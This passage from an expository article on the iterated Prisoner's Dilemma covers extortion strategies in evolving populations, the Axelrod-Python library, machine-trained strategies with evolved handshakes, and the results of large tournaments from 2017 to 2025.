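The extortioner never loses in this table, but ALLC is the only opponent against which it earns more than the 3 points that two cooperators each get. It earns only 1 point against TFT, because TFT equalizes the two scores while the extortioner makes its own gain above 1 point three times its opponent's, and both conditions can hold only if neither player gains anything. Rapoport and colleagues found the same conflict between winning matches and scoring points in the 2004 tournament.

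### Extortion in a population

When successful strategies spread, the last row of the table matters most, because extortioners who become common mostly meet one another. Christoph Adami and Arend Hintze (2013) showed that extortionate strategies are therefore not evolutionarily stable. In a population of extortioners everyone earns 1, while a single ALLC player earns 1.91 despite being exploited in every game. ALLC therefore spreads until it makes up five ninths of the population, where both strategies earn about 2.5. If players occasionally make errors, PAVLOV would earn about 2.9 in that mixture and could spread too. Once almost everyone uses PAVLOV, PAVLOV players earn about 3 and an extortioner only 2.36.

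Adami and Hintze found an exception for extortioners that recognise their own kind and cooperate with it, as the Southampton programs did. They expected the advantage to be short-lived, because opponents would evolve ways to get around this recognition. The 2004 teams did not face this problem, since each outsider met each team program only once and had no chance to learn its recognition code.

Christian Hilbe, Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund reached a similar conclusion in 2013. In reasonably large populations, extortioners could help cooperation get started, much as TFT does, but they were not the final outcome of evolution. They persisted in very small populations. In a population of two, for example, an extortioner never meets its own copy, so its success depends on outscoring the other player. Extortion also did well when two separate populations played each other, and it favoured the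 one that evolved more slowly. The faster population adapts by cooperating more, as an opponent does when it improves its score step by step.

This work led researchers to divide strategies into partners and rivals, a classification that Hilbe, Krishnendu Chatterjee and Nowak reviewed in 2018. Rivals, such as ALLD and the extortioners, never score less than their opponents in the long run. A partner is nice, and if an opponent leaves it with less than R, it makes sure the opponent also gets less than R. Generous TFT with a low enough rate of forgiveness is a partner, as is ZDGTFT-2, which earns only 0.78 points a move against ALLD but holds ALLD to 1.89. TFT meets both definitions if nobody makes errors. Small populations and short games favour rivals, while large populations and lasting relationships favour partners.

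### Large populations and frequent new strategies

Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, gives the strongest result so far in favour of cooperation. He simulated populations in which each player chose one random opponent per generation for a very long game. Each player then either adopted a new random strategy, with probability μ, or compared scores with another player and was likely to copy that player's strategy if it had scored higher. The new strategies often contained probabilities close to 0 or 1, because most of the important strategies, such as TFT and PAVLOV, lie near those values.

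With 100 players, many versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma ended in low scores. With 1,000 players and μ = 0.01, memory-one strategies reached the highest possible average in all of them. This included games in which taking turns gives a higher average score than steady cooperation, as with Axelrod's payoffs if T were 7, and in those games the populations came to alternate.

Nowak's hardest cases were games in which a favour costs the giver almost as much as it benefits the receiver. If the benefit is 1 and the cost 0.95, two cooperators earn only 0.05 each per round, while a player who defects against a cooperator earns 1. Earlier simulations had found little cooperation at such costs, including a run with 100 players in *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity*. At a cost of 0.95, strategies that remember two rounds reached 54% of the maximum score with 100 players, 97% with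 1,000 and 99% with 10,000. Cooperation stayed high up to a cost of 0.997 and collapsed at 0.998.

Two effects explain why population size matters. First, frequent mutation keeps supplying TFT-like players, and a few of them together can invade a population of defectors. With 1,000 players, periods of defection lasted about 80,000 generations when mutation was rare but only a few hundred at μ = 0.005. Second, cooperation usually breaks down because reciprocators drift towards ALLC, as in García and van Veelen's indirect invasions. In a large population, mutation slows this drift by maintaining a varied mixture of strategies. At the best mutation rate, cooperative periods lasted about 2.5 times as long as with very rare mutation. In a population of 100, mutation only shortened cooperative periods. Even though no strategy can resist every indirect invasion, a population of 1,000 could spend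 more than 90% of its time cooperating.

Memory-one strategies still failed in many snowdrift games, in which each player does best by doing the opposite of the other. In many of these games, average payoffs are highest when the players switch roles every round, but the populations settled on strategies that hold the unequal outcome for long periods. These strategies then evolved into less efficient ones that the role-switchers could not invade. Nowak calls this the "Hold-trap". Strategies that remember two rounds escaped it.

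The cooperative outcome depends on how new strategies arise. When Nowak drew the probabilities evenly between 0 and 1, many games stayed at low scores. He also cites two studies in which mutants resembled their parents more closely and cooperation evolved less easily. A rate of one completely new strategy per hundred players per generation is more plausible for people who experiment than for animals that inherit their behaviour. The strategies also rarely made errors, usually at most one in 10,000 where they were meant to be certain. Some games stopped reaching the maximum when the minimum error rate rose to about 1%, close to the 2% at which ALLD won half of Ioannou's runs.

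## Machine-trained strategies and the largest tournaments, from 2015

Nowak's populations contained only strategies that remember one or two rounds. Another line of research collects published strategies of every form and plays them all against each other. Its main tool is Axelrod-Python, the software library that Knight's team used to rerun the second tournament.

### The Axelrod-Python library

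The library's code has been public since February 2015. Knight and colleagues explained in 2016 that they built it because it was hard to check whether a new strategy was as good as its inventor claimed. Researchers usually tested a new strategy against opponents of their own choosing. Many described their strategies too loosely for anyone else to rebuild, and some revised a strategy without renaming it.

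Anyone can add a strategy to the library by writing a short Python program and a test that checks its behaviour. By 2016 the library had 26 contributors, including an undergraduate with little programming experience and a 15-year-old who wrote several strategies. It contained about 135 strategies then and more than 200 a year later.

Contributors to the Axelrod library had to guess how some old strategies worked, and the library's *Strategy index* records their guesses. GRAASKAMP, one of the two kingmakers of the first tournament, checked whether its opponent was its own twin, but Axelrod's report does not explain how. The library's version assumes that it has met its twin if both players have made the same moves throughout. According to the index, Graaskamp probably used another method. A rerun of the first tournament with these versions would therefore be only approximate, unlike the rerun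 of the second.

### Training against the library

With so many opponents available, researchers could repeat Axelrod's 1987 experiment on a larger scale. He had bred 20 strings for 50 generations against eight programs. In *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017), Harper, Knight and colleagues bred populations of 40 for up to 500 generations against more than 170 opponents. The best ten candidates survived each generation, and recombined or mutated versions replaced the rest. A candidate's score was its average number of points, so it gained nothing by outscoring an opponent.

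They trained strategies of five forms:

| Form | What determines the next move |
|---|---|
| Look-up table | A fixed move for each combination of the opponent's first two moves and both players' last two |
| Gambler | The same table, with a probability of cooperating in each place instead of a fixed move |
| Finite automaton | The current state and the opponent's last move |
| Hidden Markov model | An automaton that changes state and chooses its moves at random, with fixed probabilities |
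| Neural network | A weighted combination of 17 inputs, such as the opponent's total defections and the round number |

The look-up table has 64 entries because it records six moves, each of which can be C or D. Axelrod's table also had 64 entries for histories, which covered both players' moves in the last three rounds. The new table replaces the oldest of these rounds with the opponent's opening moves. Tables that included opening moves generally scored better than those that did not.

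The automata had up to 16 states. According to *Strategy Archetypes*, the Axelrod library represents an automaton as a list of instructions, each giving the current state, the opponent's last move, the player's reply and the next state, so 16 states need 32 instructions. After training, two of the best automaton's 16 states were unreachable.

Harper and colleagues trained the gamblers with a particle swarm, which moves a group of candidates through the possible settings and pulls each one towards the best settings that it and the group have found so far. A gambler can use any probability, but 52 of the 64 probabilities in the largest one ended up at 0 or 1.

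### A trained rule beside TFT

The effect of training is easiest to see in a gambler that remembers only the last round, because four probabilities and an opening move describe it completely. Like TFT and PAVLOV, it cooperates in the first round. The table gives each strategy's probability of cooperating after each outcome. Each outcome lists the strategy's own move first.

| | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
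|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFT | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| PAVLOV | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Trained gambler | 1 | 0.52 | 0 | 0.12 |

The gambler never defects first. If only the opponent defects, the gambler still cooperates on the next move about half the time, whereas TFT always defects. If only the gambler defects, it keeps defecting for as long as the opponent cooperates. After both defect, it cooperates about one time in eight.

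Both TFT and the gambler earn 3 points a move against any nice strategy, so they differ only against opponents that defect first. Their long-run averages against three such opponents are:

| Opponent | TFT's points a move | Gambler's points a move |
|---|---|---|
| RANDOM | 2.25 | 2.70 |
| JOSS | 1 | 2.00 |
| ALLD | 1 | 0.80 |

Against RANDOM, the gambler soon defects and then rarely cooperates again, so it cooperates on only a fifth of its moves. Against JOSS, its forgiveness often stops the echo of defections that TFT cannot escape. It loses a little to ALLD because it keeps trying to cooperate.

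The gambler recovers slowly from errors when it plays a copy of itself. If one of the two defects by accident, it keeps defecting while the other keeps forgiving, until both defect. They return to steady cooperation only if both cooperate on the same move, which has a chance of about 1.5% each time. Recovery takes about 100 moves on average, compared with two for a pair of PAVLOV players.

Training also produced GRIM, a one-round rule without randomness that had taken over most of Linster's population of two-state automata.

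### The tournaments of 2017

Harper and colleagues then played 176 strategies against each other in games of 200 moves and repeated the tournament 50,000 times. They left out strategies that relied on knowing which round was last. The eleven highest scorers were all trained strategies. TFT won none of the repetitions.

A second tournament gave each move a 5% chance of coming out as its opposite. The table compares the two.

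| Strategy | Points a move, no noise | Rank | Points a move, 5% noise | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look-up table | 2.955 | 1 | below 2.35 | below 15 |
| Hidden Markov model | 2.954 | 2 | 2.392 | 6 |
| 16-state automaton | 2.952 | 3 | 2.375 | 10 |
| 16-state automaton, trained with noise | 2.919 | 5 | 2.515 | 3 |
| Neural network, trained with noise | 2.864 | 11 | 2.534 | 2 |
| DBS | 2.857 | 12 | 2.573 | 1 |
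| OmegaTitForTat | 2.841 | 15 | 2.387 | 8 |

DBS, the design with which Au came third in 2005, was the best human-written strategy. With noise it won at least three quarters of the repetitions, except at 1% noise, where it did not win. It took six times as long to run as the automaton trained with noise.

The look-up table probably did so badly with noise because it stores only two recent rounds. An accidental defection then looks much like a deliberate one, and the table lacks the longer record needed to tell them apart. An automaton's state or a network's running totals can hold such a record.

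The best strategies without noise were nice. They cooperated fully with one another but quickly punished weaker opponents, and exploited some of them. They won few matches. The look-up table outscored about 48 of its 175 opponents, while ALLD outscored about 162 but was not among the leaders on points. Harper and colleagues suggest that training did not lead to extortion because several opponents in the library retaliate as harshly as GRIM.

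### Training to take over a population

Knight, Harper and colleagues (2018), in *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms*, changed the training objective to success in the Moran process, a standard model of evolution in a small population of fixed size. At each step, one player is copied, with a probability proportional to its total score, and the copy replaces a randomly chosen player. The process ends when all players use the same strategy.

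They ran this process for every pair among 164 strategies, in populations of 2 to 14 players, repeating each starting mixture 1,000 times. They also trained three automata for it. Each candidate began as half the population and had to displace the opponent that made up the other half.

Two of the three automata evolved what the study calls a handshake, an opening that nobody had programmed. The first plays C, C, D and continues to cooperate only with an opponent that has done the same. The second plays C, D, D against its own copy and then cooperates. These openings work like TAT-FOR-TIT's opening defection and the Southampton team's codes. Two copies of the first automaton lose only 2 points each on the third move, so each ends a 200-move game with 598 points instead of 600.

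In a population of 14, a newcomer that plays exactly as the natives do has a one in 14 chance of taking over, or 7%. The best invader, the 16-state automaton from the 2017 study, has no handshake and took over in 21% of cases on average. The first handshaking automaton ranked only 46th as an invader, but when it held 13 of the 14 places it survived 99.7% of the time, compared with the 93% that would be expected of a native population with no advantage. Only Collective Strategy, which its author designed with a handshake, survived more often.

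A handshake helps a strategy only where copies of it are common. A lone newcomer meets no copies, and the defection in its handshake turns other strategies against it. The same is nearly true in a large tournament, where at most one opponent is a copy. This explains why strategies trained for points did not evolve handshakes, even though much the same algorithm produced the strategies that did.

The third automaton, trained with 1% noise, has no handshake. It tolerates a few defections and then defects for the rest of the game. It was better at invading than the two handshaking automata but worse at resisting invasion.

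Extortioners did well only in the smallest population. The best of them ranked 16th as an invader in a population of two and 145th in a population of 14, in line with the theoretical results of Adami, Hintze, Hilbe and others.

These contests involved only two strategies at a time and no mutation, so they do not show how long a handshaking population would last if new strategies kept arriving. The two handshaking automata also evolved without noise, and one wrong move in the opening could make two copies play each other as if they were different strategies.

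### The tournament of 272 strategies

For *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight's team also enlarged the 1980 field in two ways, first by adding the strategies from Stewart and Plotkin's 2012 tournament. ZDGTFT-2 won with 2.834 points a move, followed by k42r with 2.825, generous TFT with 2.819 and TFT with 2.812. A fairly small group of new opponents was enough to put TFT in fourth place.

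The other enlarged field had 272 strategies, and the team had used it to work out the effect of extra contestants. Eleven of its top 16 were trained strategies.

| Rank | Strategy | Points a move | Share of moves on which it cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Look-up table | 2.802 | 75.6% |
| 2 | Hidden Markov model | 2.788 | 75.1% |
| 3 | OmegaTitForTat | 2.786 | 75.0% |
| 4 | Neural network, 5 hidden nodes | 2.784 | 72.0% |
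| 5 | Neural network, 10 hidden nodes | 2.782 | 73.9% |
| 6 | 16-state automaton | 2.780 | 73.1% |
| 9 | Gradual (original version) | 2.757 | 80.8% |
| 15 | DBS | 2.739 | 75.0% |
| 16 | k42r | 2.735 | 82.0% |

Gradual answers each new defection with a longer run of defections, then cooperates twice to restore mutual cooperation. The best of the 1980 entries was k42r, which had nearly won the reproduced tournament. TFT was not in the top 16. Strategies cooperated on an average of 63% of moves, compared with 75% among the original 63 programs, so a strategy could no longer do well mainly by cooperating with willing partners.

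Noise helped the old programs, the best of which came fifth when 1% of moves went wrong and third when 5% did. Knight's team attributes this to the more complex programs' extra features, which had also helped k42r in the noisy rerun of the original field. The 2017 results suggest that the trained strategies also lost some of their advantage because most of them had been trained without noise.

### Five properties compared with Axelrod's four rules

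Because a single tournament tests only one field of strategies, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, ran about 45,600 tournaments with different fields. For each group of four tournaments, a program drew between 3 and 195 strategies at random from a pool of 195. The same strategies played one tournament with games of fixed length, one with random errors (noise), one with a random end, and one with both errors and a random end. The main analysis kept only tournaments in which the chance of an error or of the game ending was at most 10% per move.

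No strategy did best in all four kinds of tournament. Hidden Markov models led in games of fixed length, DBS in noisy games and the 16-state automaton in games of random length. Raider won when games had both noise and random length, but was not in the top 15 in any of the other three kinds. The most consistent strategy was the automaton trained with noise, which came second or fourth in every kind.

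The study replaces Axelrod's four rules with five:

| Axelrod (1984) | Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) |
|---|---|
| Don't be envious | Be a little envious |
| Don't be the first to defect | Be nice if there is no noise or games are long |
| Reciprocate both cooperation and defection | Reciprocate, but retaliate more readily in short games and be generous when there is noise |
| Don't be too clever | Cleverness is acceptable |
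| – | Adapt to the environment, in particular to how much others cooperate |

The case that successful strategies were envious rests partly on the finding that strategies tended to rank higher the more closely their behaviour resembled a zero-determinant strategy. But TFT is itself a zero-determinant strategy, the one that makes the two scores equal, so a close resemblance is not good evidence of envy. Axelrod's rule against envy was also about goals, and the trained strategies never aimed to outscore anyone, because training rewarded only their own points. The winners did exploit weak opponents, but this conflicts more with Axelrod's expectation that exploitation would not succeed than with his rule against envy.

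The two lists mostly agree on niceness. Axelrod had also advised players who were unlikely to meet again to defect at once, and defectors won some of the tournaments with a random end. The new condition is noise, since strategies that cooperated more tended to rank lower where errors were common.

Winners typically cooperated about half the time after a round in which only the opponent had defected, as the trained gambler does, and they forgave less in short games. The evidence for generosity is weaker across all strategies than among winners, because strategies that forgave more often tended to rank lower in every kind of tournament, including noisy ones. Strategies such as ALLC, which forgive everything, may partly explain this.

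The trained strategies and DBS are far more complicated than TFT, and they usually beat it. Axelrod's warning against being too clever still fits programs that people write by hand. Harper and colleagues noted that DBS was the only such program in the library that did consistently well, and that people seem to find complex strategies hard to design. A training program can discard thousands of complicated strategies that fail.

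In most kinds of tournament, the winner's rate of cooperation was close to the average for the field. Glynatsi and colleagues suggest that this helps explain TFT's early success, since copying the opponent's moves keeps the two players' rates about equal. The field's average is hard to match directly, because a player sees only its own game. The pattern also fits the 2025 tournament poorly, since all of the top 16 cooperated on at least 70% of moves in a field that averaged 63%.

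### How far the trained strategies generalise

The rules that beat TFT in Axelrod's 1987 experiment specialized in exploiting one of eight fixed opponents. The 2017 strategies might be specialized too, since they played their tournaments mostly against the opponents they had trained against. Harper and colleagues acknowledge that the best settings depend on the pool of opponents.

A larger pool makes it less rewarding to specialise against a single opponent. In 1987 one opponent could account for 16% of a string's score. Among 170 opponents, each counts for about 0.6%, so a strategy has to do well against many of them. But the pool is less varied than its size suggests, because the library contains many versions of the same ideas, such as several extortioners and several strategies that poll a team of others. A way of exploiting one version may work on the others.

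The trained strategies seem able to handle unfamiliar opponents. Most of them trained on an earlier version of the library that lacked DBS and several other strategies, yet they outscored DBS in play without noise. They also stayed on top in 2025, after the 1980 programs had joined the field, but their lead had narrowed. The look-up table was 0.114 points a move ahead of OmegaTitForTat in 2017 and only 0.016 ahead in the 2025 field of 272. Adding the old programs raised OmegaTitForTat from 12th place among the library strategies to third overall.

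Specialisation was much clearer when noise was added, and the look-up table fell from first place to below fifteenth. Training with noise reduced the problem. In matches without noise, the 16-state automaton trained this way scored only 0.033 points a move less than its counterpart, and in matches with noise it scored 0.140 more. Glynatsi and colleagues compare this to machine learning in general, where adding random errors to training data often makes a model more robust.

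A stricter test would train players against part of the library and then evaluate them only against the rest. Self-play, in which a player trains against itself, also avoids dependence on a fixed list. The library now includes a player that Marc-Olivier Derouin trained this way, which analyses the game with an attention mechanism, the central component of large language models. But self-play can make a player too specialised. The automaton that opens with C, C, D trained in populations where half the players were its copies, and it ended up cooperating with almost no other strategy.
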